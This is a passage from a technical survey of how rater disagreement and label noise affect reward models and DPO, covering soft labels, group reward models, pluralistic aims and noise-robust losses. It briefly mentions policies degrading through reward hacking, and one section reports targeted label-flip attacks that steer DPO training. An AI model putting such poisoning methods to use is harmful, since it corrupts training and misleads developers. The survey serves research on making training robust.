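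An AUROC of 0.615 is still modest. Given one contested pair and one agreed pair, the model misidentifies which is contested 38% of the time. That is too unreliable for deleting pairs automatically, but it can help a developer choose what to inspect. Zhang and colleagues applied their HelpSteer2 detector to WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, and read the 50 prompts with the highest predicted disagreement. For 21 of them, some models had complied and others had refused, and another 8 were underspecified. Finding these prompts with human votes would have required several raters per prompt.

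### Accuracy and policies

Fang and colleagues compared training targets on the same data, using a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. They measured accuracy on RewardBench and on a set of votes by chatbot users.

| Training target | MultiPref, RewardBench | MultiPref, user votes | HelpSteer3, RewardBench | HelpSteer3, user votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 75.9% | 57.1% | 77.7% | 60.3% |
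| Soft labels | 71.7% | 59.3% | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| Mean and spread | 73.2% | 57.7% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| Mean and spread, with DeepSeek's quality ratings | 80.4% | 58.2% | 83.8% | 61.4% |

Models trained on soft labels predicted user votes slightly better than models trained on majority labels, but their RewardBench scores were 4.2 points lower with one dataset and 1.7 points higher with the other. The method in the last row scored much higher on RewardBench than soft labels did, but predicted user votes about equally well. Most of its advantage probably comes from DeepSeek's judgments of the responses, since the plain mean-and-spread model lacks that advantage.

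Soft labels did more for the predicted probabilities. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On user votes, the MultiPref model scored 0.236 with soft labels and 0.295 with majority labels. The majority-label model was so overconfident that its probabilities were worse than useless. (With HelpSteer3, both versions did worse than 0.25.)

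The team then used the MultiPref reward models to train a small policy with PPO and scored its responses with a gold reward model. Majority labels, soft labels and the plain mean-and-spread model had performed similarly in best-of-N, but under PPO the policies trained with majority labels and the plain mean-and-spread model soon got worse, which the team attributes to reward hacking. The soft-label policy did not decline in the same way. This is encouraging, but majority labels also produce larger margins, so the scale of the rewards may explain part of the difference.

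Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) claim a larger benefit in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to gender-related prompts, then trained seven models with DPO on different versions of the toxicity ratings. Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking the majority vote.

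However, training on every rating uses 5,475 examples, while training on majority votes uses at most 1,761, one per response. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the value of disagreement from the value of three times as much data. A fair test would compare training on 1,761 randomly drawn individual ratings with training on the majority labels.

*Beyond the Binary* tested its offset on 150 pairs of responses. Three people estimated how many out of ten users would prefer each response, and the paper compared their estimates with a reward model's predictions. The offset raised the correlation from 0.572 to 0.626 on the 106 prompts with several acceptable answers, but made no real difference on the 44 with a single right answer (0.802 and 0.799).

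That is the expected pattern, but the evidence is weak. The offsets came from ten sampled answers by one language model, not from ten people. The researchers trained their version at several learning rates, kept the best, and compared it with a publicly available reward model. They did not train a version the same way without the offset, so some of the gain may come from the tuning.

### Pooled votes and the Borda count

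Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the rater was or which instructions they followed. They prove that when labels depend on hidden context, ordinary Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, the average share of votes a response gets against the alternatives.

With two responses, the Borda winner is the one that most people prefer, but with three it may not be. If 60% of raters rank the responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, B wins the Borda count even though most raters prefer A.

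| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Suppose 60% of raters rank response A first of three and the other 40% rank it last. Nobody ranks B last, and B does best on average. A reward model trained on all the votes gives B the highest score. If the developer first replaces the votes with majority labels, A scores highest instead, because a majority prefers it to each of the others. Majority voting can therefore change which response the reward model prefers, as well as clean the labels, though neither preference is a mistake.

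Borda counts also reward strategic voting. If A's supporters falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's average drops to 40% and A wins. Ordinary crowdworkers have little reason to do this, but people who care how a public model handles a political question might.

The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of responses is compared equally often, and that the reward model can give any response any score. Preference datasets often have only two responses per prompt, so the theorem's result can hold only roughly in real training.

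Soft labels record how many raters disagree, but not how much the outcome matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone. They give the example of a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from wealthier families. Most users would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20% who need it and takes 1 point from everyone else. Including it would then have an average benefit of 1.2 points per user but lose 80% of comparisons.

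They also tested their method on HH-RLHF, where the hidden context was the instructions given to raters. Raters had labeled half of the dataset for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. The researchers trained reward models on both halves without marking which half each example came from, then tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The cautious versions scored each response at the 1st percentile of its predicted score distribution.

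| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Predicted share of each score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Predicted share of each score, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a spread did not help until the researchers used it to lower the scores of responses that might be very bad by one of the two standards. A developer who had recorded which instructions each rater followed could have trained two reward models instead.

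### Reward models for groups and individuals

If a developer knows which labels came from the same person, raters can be grouped by their choices. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, do this in four steps:

1. Start with one reward model for each expected group.
2. Assign each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's labels.
3. Retrain each reward model on its assigned raters, and repeat until the groups stop changing.
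4. Train the policy with PPO, at each step using the reward model of whichever group the policy currently serves worst.

The last step aims for

maximum over π of [minimum over groups u of R_u(π)]

where R_u(π) is the average reward that group u gets from policy π, after the usual penalty for drifting.

Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to imitate raters with two opposing sets of preferences. A single reward model predicted 70.4% of one group's choices when the groups were the same size, but only 42.0% when the other group was ten times as large, which is worse than guessing.

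They then measured how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained policy's answer over the starting model's. The table shows the result for whichever group did worse.

| Preference set | One reward model, 10:1 raters | One reward model, equal groups | MaxMin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.1% | 52.0% | 57.5% |
| Second | 46.0% | 53.7% | 54.5% |
| Third | 45.0% | 52.6% | 55.6% |

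The MaxMin reward models were trained on equal-sized groups of raters, so the middle column is the fair comparison. MaxMin is ahead there by 1 to 6 points, but with 50 test prompts, each of those differences could be due to chance. Balancing the groups helped more than MaxMin did, and developers can do it by recruiting differently or giving the smaller group's labels more weight.

Deciding which group is worst served is also difficult. Adding ten points to all of one group's scores doesn't change its predicted choices, but it makes that group look much better off. The developer has to choose a common zero and scale before comparing groups, and that choice helps determine whom the policy serves.

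A further step is to give each rater a separate reward model. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, had a language model discuss examples with each of 30 people and ask which features mattered to them. A language model then used each person's conversation as instructions for judging new cases. This method was 9% to 12% more accurate than a version without the reflective questions. The tasks were judging whether a simulated apple picker behaved respectfully and choosing what a self-driving car should do in a moral dilemma, so the result may not carry over to chatbot responses.

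Blair and colleagues point out that finer-grained models have less data for each pattern they must learn. One remedy is a latent variable, a short list of numbers that a model infers from a person's earlier labels and feeds into a shared reward model. Everyone's labels help train the shared model, while only the list differs from person to person.

Even so, these models may work worst for the people they are meant to help, the raters who disagree most with others. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 methods of predicting individual raters on 46 datasets, covering subjects such as hate speech and politeness. The squared error rose by 0.025 times the squared range of the scale for each standard deviation increase in a rater's disagreement with others. On a scale from 0 to 100, that could turn a typical error of 20 points into one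 of about 25. The number of labels a rater had supplied made no significant difference to the error.

Some of those raters may have been careless, and no method can predict random answers. Lowmanstone and colleagues assume that the datasets record people's real judgements. They suggest that dataset creators who want accurate models should write guidelines that increase agreement. Such guidelines would probably raise measured accuracy, but partly by leaving fewer unusual opinions to predict.

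### Three forms of pluralism

Whether a quality control is harmful depends on what the developer wants to do with the disagreement. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three aims.

An Overton-pluralistic model gives the whole range of reasonable answers, either separately or combined in one response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society considers acceptable. Training such a model requires data that includes every reasonable view, but the exact share of votes for each doesn't matter. Developers can correct factual errors, remove raters who answer at random and even take majority votes within groups, but they can't safely remove contested prompts or raters with unusual views.

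*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several perspectives, so presenting them doesn't require a separate model for each group.

A steerable model adopts a particular perspective when asked, so each of its training labels needs to be linked to a rater, a group or a stated preference. Checking agreement within a group is then sensible, but requiring agreement across groups would remove the differences the model is supposed to learn.

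Reward models are not yet very good at judging which style of response suits a prompt. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) built a benchmark of 1,097 items, each with four responses in different styles. They wrote a prompt to suit each response, such as a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery or for an explanation aimed at teenagers at a safety workshop. The best of 24 reward models picked the right response from a pair 70% of the time. The best result for choosing among all four was 49%, compared with 25% for guessing.

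The reward model that did best on pairs ranked the four responses in the same order for all three wordings of a prompt only 58% of the time. Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, and Zhou and Li did not train policies, so the effect on users is unknown. But the prompts stated what the user wanted, which should have made the task easier than if the reward models had to infer it from past choices.

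A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a target population would. This aim allows the fewest quality controls, because anything that changes the shares of votes changes the target. Majority voting, closest-three filtering and the removal of contested items are unsuitable. An unrepresentative group of raters is also unsuitable, even if the developer keeps every label. Removing unstable raters is defensible, but the developer should check whether it shifts the balance of opinion.

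*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) reports that few researchers try to match the distribution of a model's outputs to human values. Soft labels alone won't produce that match, because reinforcement learning amplifies even a small preference when the penalty for moving away from the starting policy is weak. Suppose the starting policy gives answers A and B equally often, and 60% of people prefer A. If the penalty's weight, β, is 0.1, the best policy gives A 98% of the time. It gives A 60% of the time only if β is 1.

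### Cost, careless raters and the need to choose

These methods can require more labels, which cost more money. *Beyond the Binary* used synthetic votes because collecting new human ones for existing datasets would have been prohibitively expensive. But the methods don't necessarily need several raters to label the same pair. Soft-label training can work with one label per pair from randomly assigned raters, since the model averages over similar pairs. Group and individual models need many labels from each rater, but these can be on different pairs.

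Collecting several votes per pair is most useful for testing, but even there a few votes can't measure disagreement precisely. If 60% of people prefer A, the majority of five raters will favor B about a third of the time. Measuring the share who prefer A to within ten percentage points takes about 90 votes for a single pair.

A more serious objection is that training on disagreement can mistake carelessness for a real difference of opinion. If a fifth of raters choose at random and everyone else prefers A, the votes will split 90 to 10. A soft label will record a 10% minority preference for B that doesn't exist, and a mean-and-spread model may learn that the responses are divisive.

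Grouping raters by their choices may not separate careless raters from those who really disagree. People who always pick the longer response to save time are easy to predict, so they may well get their own reward model. MaxMin would then optimize for their choices whenever they were the worst-served group. Repeated questions won't identify these raters, because their answers are consistent, but pairs in which the longer response is plainly wrong should.

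Finally, a model has to give one answer when a user asks for one, even if raters disagree about which is best. It can sometimes offer two versions or ask a question first, but it can't both help with a dangerous request and refuse it. The developer must decide whether to follow the majority, find a compromise or protect the worst-served group. The developer can compare the results of these rules before choosing one, but only if filtering hasn't removed the dissenting raters' labels.

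## Noise-robust losses as a substitute for filtering

Noise-robust losses assume, as filters do, that some labels are wrong, whereas soft labels and group models treat a dissenting label as information about people. Unlike filters, these losses keep every pair and change the training objective so that wrong labels do less harm. If they worked well enough, a developer could skip the extra raters and the deletions. In experiments, the best of them undo roughly half to three quarters of the harm from randomly flipped labels. But they can magnify errors that follow a pattern, and they leave much for data cleaning to fix.

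### Conservative and robust DPO

Let L(w,l) be the ordinary DPO loss for a pair in which the label favors response w over response l. L(l,w) is the loss the same pair would have with the label reversed, and e is the share of labels that the developer assumes are flipped. Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, mixes the two:

(1 − e)L(w,l) + eL(l,w)

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the second term instead and rescale the result:

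[(1 − e)L(w,l) − eL(l,w)] / (1 − 2e)

If the policy has a β-scaled margin of 2 in favor of the labeled choice in a pair, L(w,l) is 0.127 and L(l,w) is 2.127. With e at 0.2, the conservative objective is 0.527 and the robust one is −0.540.

The subtraction makes the robust loss unbiased, which means that its average over random flips equals the loss the pair would have had with a correct label. Suppose w really is better. The label is correct with probability 1 − e, and with probability e the two responses change places, so the average is

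{(1 − e)[(1 − e)L(w,l) − eL(l,w)] + e[(1 − e)L(l,w) − eL(w,l)]} / (1 − 2e)

The L(l,w) terms cancel, leaving [(1 − e)² − e²]L(w,l) / (1 − 2e). Since (1 − e)² − e² equals 1 − 2e, this simplifies to L(w,l). In the example, the robust loss is −0.540 for the 80% of labels that are correct and 2.794 for the 20% that are flipped, so the average is 0.127.

Conservative DPO discourages extreme confidence in any one label, but it doesn't correct for flips in this sense. In the earlier example, where 90% of people prefer A and a fifth of the labels are flipped, plain training learns a margin of 1.05 instead of 2.20. Robust DPO recovers the 2.20, while conservative DPO learns only 0.59 because it applies the flip rate a second time to data that already contains the flips.

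### What a negative loss does to training

A negative loss is harmless in itself, because training follows the slope of the loss and ignores its height. The losses for the two possible labels always differ by exactly the margin m (here 2.127 − 0.127 = 2), so both formulas simplify:

Conservative: L(w,l) + e × m

Robust: L(w,l) − [e / (1 − 2e)] × m

Conservative DPO therefore adds a constant pull against the label to plain DPO, while robust DPO adds a constant push towards the label. At a margin of 2, plain DPO widens the margin with a strength of 0.12 and robust DPO widens it with a strength of 0.45. Conservative DPO narrows it with a strength of 0.08, because the margin has already passed that method's target of 1.39.

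Plain DPO's push shrinks toward zero as the margin grows, but robust DPO's never drops below 0.33 in this example, so its loss can fall without limit. Flipped labels are supposed to offset this. At the same margin, each flipped label pushes the other way with a strength of 1.21. With four correct labels for every flipped one, the average push is 0.12, the same as plain DPO would give with clean labels.

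Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so only the labels on similar pairs can offset a wrong one. A large policy that trains on the same data several times can memorise individual pairs, and then nothing stops it from widening the margin on every labeled pair, including the mislabeled ones.

The correction also can't restore information. For a simple class of policies, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error of robust DPO is at most proportional to

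[1 / (1 − 2e)] × √(d / n)

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of pairs. Keeping this bound constant at a 30% flip rate takes 6.3 times as much data, the same factor as for plain training on close pairs. With unlimited data, all three losses would also rank the two responses the same way, since each prefers whichever response wins most of the labels.

### Losses that discount suspect labels

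IPO (identity preference optimization) uses a squared loss with the same finite target margin, t, for every pair. If a share P of the labels favors response A, the best margin is t(2P − 1), and randomly flipping a share e of the labels multiplies every such margin by 1 − 2e. This uniform shrinkage is easier to correct than the uneven shrinkage from the Bradley-Terry loss, because a developer can undo it by changing one setting.

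Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), gives less weight to pairs with a high loss. Its objective is

−β′ log[average of exp(−loss/β′)]

where β′ controls how sharply the weights differ. With β′ at 1, a pair's weight is proportional to the probability that the policy gives to its label. A label with a probability of 12% gets about a seventh of the weight of one with 88%.

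Other methods estimate the chance of error separately for each pair. *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model* (Deng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) derives a safety score from the policy's internal activations and uses it to set the mixing weight in conservative DPO. Averaged over three safety benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model gave unsafe responses 25.7% of the time after plain DPO and 21.4% after the full method. But plain DPO reached 22.8% when trained on new pairs ranked by the same safety score, so the new data accounts for most of the gain.

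The newest loss comes from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, a different team from the Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA. If the model gives the labeled choice a probability p of being truly better, the loss is

−log[(1 − e)p + e(1 − p)]

The expression in brackets is the chance of seeing this label from a rater who errs at rate e. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues considered the same expression in 2024 but didn't use it, because its average over label flips doesn't equal the clean loss. Wang and colleagues call it the unbiased loss and prove that its best solution is still the right one.

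The losses differ most in how they treat a label that the model contradicts. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the model towards the label when e = 0.2.

| Model's margin for the labeled choice | Plain | Conservative | Robust | Unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 | 0.23 |
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.32 | 0.05 |

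Robust DPO gives the most weight to the labels that the model considers least probable. The unbiased loss and Dr. DPO give those labels almost no weight. In effect, both filter the data gradually during training, based on the half-trained model's predictions. Like filters built from an early reward model, they can lock in whatever the model learns first, such as a preference for longer answers.

### Tests with added flips

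Wang and colleagues compared these losses on Anthropic's helpfulness data and Reddit summaries, with the original labels and with 20% or 40% flipped at random. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each reward model picked the best of 20 responses, and GPT-5 compared that pick with an ordinary response from the starting model. GPT-5 also compared the DPO policies with the starting model in this way. The table averages the win rates over the two datasets and two models.

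| Training loss | No added flips | 20% added | 40% added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, plain | 76.0% | 71.6% | 61.5% |
| Reward model, conservative | 76.5% | 71.3% | 63.2% |
| Reward model, robust | 74.9% | 73.0% | 64.5% |
| Reward model, unbiased | 78.3% | 76.0% | 70.0% |
| Plain DPO | 76.7% | 69.7% | 59.7% |
| Conservative DPO | 73.7% | 68.0% | 59.8% |
| IPO | 81.5% | 79.3% | 69.9% |
| Robust DPO | 84.3% | 79.5% | 75.0% |
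| Dr. DPO | 84.5% | 82.6% | 75.8% |
| Unbiased DPO | 86.3% | 85.0% | 76.8% |

Conservative losses gave almost no benefit in either DPO or reward model training. Raising the share of added label flips from zero to 40% lowered plain DPO's score by 17 points, and lowered the scores of robust DPO, Dr. DPO and unbiased DPO by about nine points each. For reward models, the robust loss helped by only three points at 40% added flips and did slightly worse than the standard loss on the original labels. The unbiased loss did better, but its score still fell eight points with the added flips.

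With no added flips, the Llama model won 72% of comparisons on Reddit summaries when trained with plain DPO and 86% to 87% when trained with IPO, robust DPO or Dr. DPO. Wang and colleagues attribute such gains to errors already in the data. These datasets certainly contain errors, but three losses that work so differently are unlikely to repair them to the same extent. A more likely explanation is that plain DPO was badly set up for this task. It trained for three epochs with a fixed β, while robust DPO, Dr. DPO and the unbiased losses each had the best of three settings at every noise level.

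People saw a smaller difference than GPT-5 did in the one condition where both judged. For the Qwen model on the helpfulness data with 40% flips, three people judged responses to 100 prompts. Their judgments gave win rates of 67.6% for unbiased DPO and 62.6% for plain DPO, compared with 71% and 62% from GPT-5 on the same prompts. With 100 prompts, a five-point gap could easily be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues also made flips more likely on pairs whose responses had similar reward scores. At an average flip rate of 40%, plain DPO won 56.4% of comparisons, robust DPO 63.7% and unbiased DPO 68.0%. So the correction tolerates errors that cluster on close pairs. But these errors weren't biased toward any particular kind of response, unlike those of raters who prefer long or flattering ones.

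### Flips that follow a pattern

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) flipped 30% of 160,000 labels on pairs of Reddit comments in three ways: at random, on the pairs whose responses differed most, and on pairs selected to drive the policy towards the opposite of what it should learn. They gave robust DPO the true flip rate. They then scored the resulting policy by its distance from one trained with plain DPO on clean labels, so zero is a perfect score.

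| Method | Random flips | Most different pairs | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Robust DPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| Plain DPO with an added penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Removing the 30% most different pairs | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |

Robust DPO cut the distance by three quarters when flips were random, but nearly quadrupled it when they were targeted. The constant extra push explains both results. The extra pushes from randomly flipped labels point in unrelated directions and largely cancel, but they add up when the wrong labels all err in the same direction. Dr. DPO failed for a different reason. Once the policy has learned the planted pattern, the correct labels look suspicious instead of the wrong ones.

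The filter in the last row wasn't reliable either. It did very well when the flips happened to fall on the pairs it removed, barely better than plain DPO when they were random, and worse when they were targeted. Of the methods in the table, a simple penalty for moving away from the starting parameters was the steadiest, though it lowered accuracy somewhat when the flips were random.

These policies have only 384 parameters, and the score measures distance from a clean policy, not the quality of responses. The last column is a worst case, since raters don't coordinate an attack. But an ordinary shared bias works in the same direction. In the earlier example of raters who favor length, the better response wins only 40% of the votes, and plain training gives it a margin of −0.4. Robust DPO with e at 0.2 gives it −0.7, because the method treats the majority's choice as correct and assumes that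 flipped labels have made the preference look weaker than it is.

### Robust losses with and without cleaning

A robust loss that could replace filtering should do well on uncleaned data and gain little from cleaning. PrefCleanBench, the benchmark of automatic cleaning methods, lets us check both. Yeh and Li trained the same Llama model with each of eight losses, before and after removing the pairs that a majority of six reward models voted against. The table gives the gold reward before and after cleaning for three of these losses.

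| Loss | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 6.00 to 7.29 | 4.11 to 4.25 | 6.32 to 8.48 | 6.51 to 6.83 |
| IPO | 5.57 to 6.50 | 3.42 to 3.72 | 4.81 to 7.21 | 6.58 to 6.76 |
| Robust DPO | 4.24 to 5.39 | 3.66 to 3.79 | 4.90 to 6.04 | 5.81 to 6.16 |

Robust DPO did not substitute for filtering. On uncleaned data, it scored below plain DPO on all four datasets, and even on cleaned data it scored below plain DPO on uncleaned data. Cleaning raised its score on all four datasets, and on three of them the gain was about as large as the gain for plain DPO. If the loss had already dealt with the errors that the filter removes, cleaning should have helped robust DPO less than plain DPO.

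One reason may be that much of what the filter removes has problems other than label error. A loss that corrects labels can't fix a vague prompt with two invented answers, for example. When Yeh and Li kept only the 6,000 most complex prompts, without checking any labels, robust DPO also improved on all four datasets, and on two of them by more than with the majority vote.

The comparison is partly unfair to robust DPO, because nobody had measured the flip rate in these datasets. The listed training settings don't include the rate that robust DPO assumed. That rate was presumably above zero, because at zero the two losses are identical and the scores should have been much closer. Wang and colleagues chose the rate separately for each condition, and robust DPO did far better in their experiments. PrefCleanBench's result is therefore strong evidence against switching to robust DPO with an unverified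 rate, but weaker evidence against using it with a carefully tuned one.

### Where the flip rate comes from

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the developer knows the flip rate, and suggest finding it in practice by testing several values on held-out data. If the same raters labeled the held-out pairs, those labels have the same biases as the training data, and the test will favor whichever rate best reproduces them.

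Agreement between raters looks like a better source, but it counts differences in taste as errors. Suppose again that 70% of raters firmly prefer short answers and 30% long ones. Two raters agree on 58% of such pairs. A developer who blames random error for all the disagreement will infer a flip rate of 30%, since 0.7² + 0.3² is 0.58. The corrected losses then take short answers to be what everybody wants:

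| Loss and assumed flip rate | Learned margin for short answers |
|---|---|
| Plain | 0.85 |
| Conservative, 20% | 0.49 |
| Robust or unbiased, 20% | 1.61 |
| Robust or unbiased, 30% or more | No upper limit |

At 20%, the correction has almost the same effect on this minority as collecting five votes and keeping the closest three, which gave a margin of 1.64. At 30%, its effect is larger than that of any filter in that comparison. Yeh and Li warn that automatic cleaning may remove minority viewpoints, and a corrected loss can suppress them even though it deletes no labels.

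Wang and colleagues see an advantage in the unbiased loss because it still gives the right answer when the assumed flip rate is too high. This holds if, as they assume, every pair has one true preference. Their recommended default corresponds to a flip rate of 44%, so when at least 56% of people prefer one response, the loss treats everyone else's labels as mistakes. Their guarantee also covers error rates that vary between pairs, as long as the assumed rate is below 50% and no lower than the highest of them. It doesn't cover misleading pairs, on which most raters are wrong.

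Showing raters the same pair twice would give a better estimate of random error, since it doesn't count unusual tastes as mistakes. If lapses flip 10% of a rater's labels, independently each time, the rater will match their own earlier choice on 82% of repeated pairs. None of these experiments used repeated pairs to set the flip rate.

### What each approach costs

A noise-robust loss needs no new labels and only a line or two of code. Finding the flip rate takes the most time. By Yeh and Li's figures, a DPO run on an 8-billion-parameter model takes up to an hour and a half on four high-end GPUs, so trying three rates instead of one adds at most three hours, plus the time to compare the results. Having six reward models vote on all of HH-RLHF takes under six hours on the same machine. The difference is small enough that running time shouldn't decide between the two methods.

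Filtering on disagreement between people is much more expensive, because each pair needs several labels. It also wastes information if errors are random. With the earlier budget of 3,000 labels from raters who are each right 70% of the time, single labels on 3,000 close pairs carry as much information as 480 clean labels. Three votes on each of 1,000 such pairs are equivalent to 323 clean labels when merged by majority, and to 270 when only the unanimous pairs are kept. A developer who accepts the assumptions behind robust DPO should therefore collect single labels on more pairs and filter nothing, provided there are enough good prompts.

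Filters are more useful for faults that correcting labels cannot fix. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* shows one such fault with film reviews. It kept the DPO labels the same but added weaker responses to the examples the model imitated before DPO. At the same distance from its starting point, the resulting policy earned a clearly lower reward than the policy trained without those responses, until both had drifted a long way.

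Filtering and noise-robust losses complement each other when they deal with different faults. A developer can screen out hopeless prompts, check factual claims and remove raters who fail questions with known answers, then use a corrected loss for the random errors that remain. The loss must then assume a lower flip rate. If screening cuts random errors from 25% to 15% and the loss still assumes 25%, it will treat the preferences of a minority of up to about 14% as errors, even if they are genuine.

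Disagreement filtering works poorly with a robust loss. In the earlier example with misleading pairs, the unanimity filter mostly removed random errors, which the loss could have handled. Of the wrong labels that remained, 96% were on the misleading pairs. Robust DPO would then push the model harder toward each of these wrong labels.
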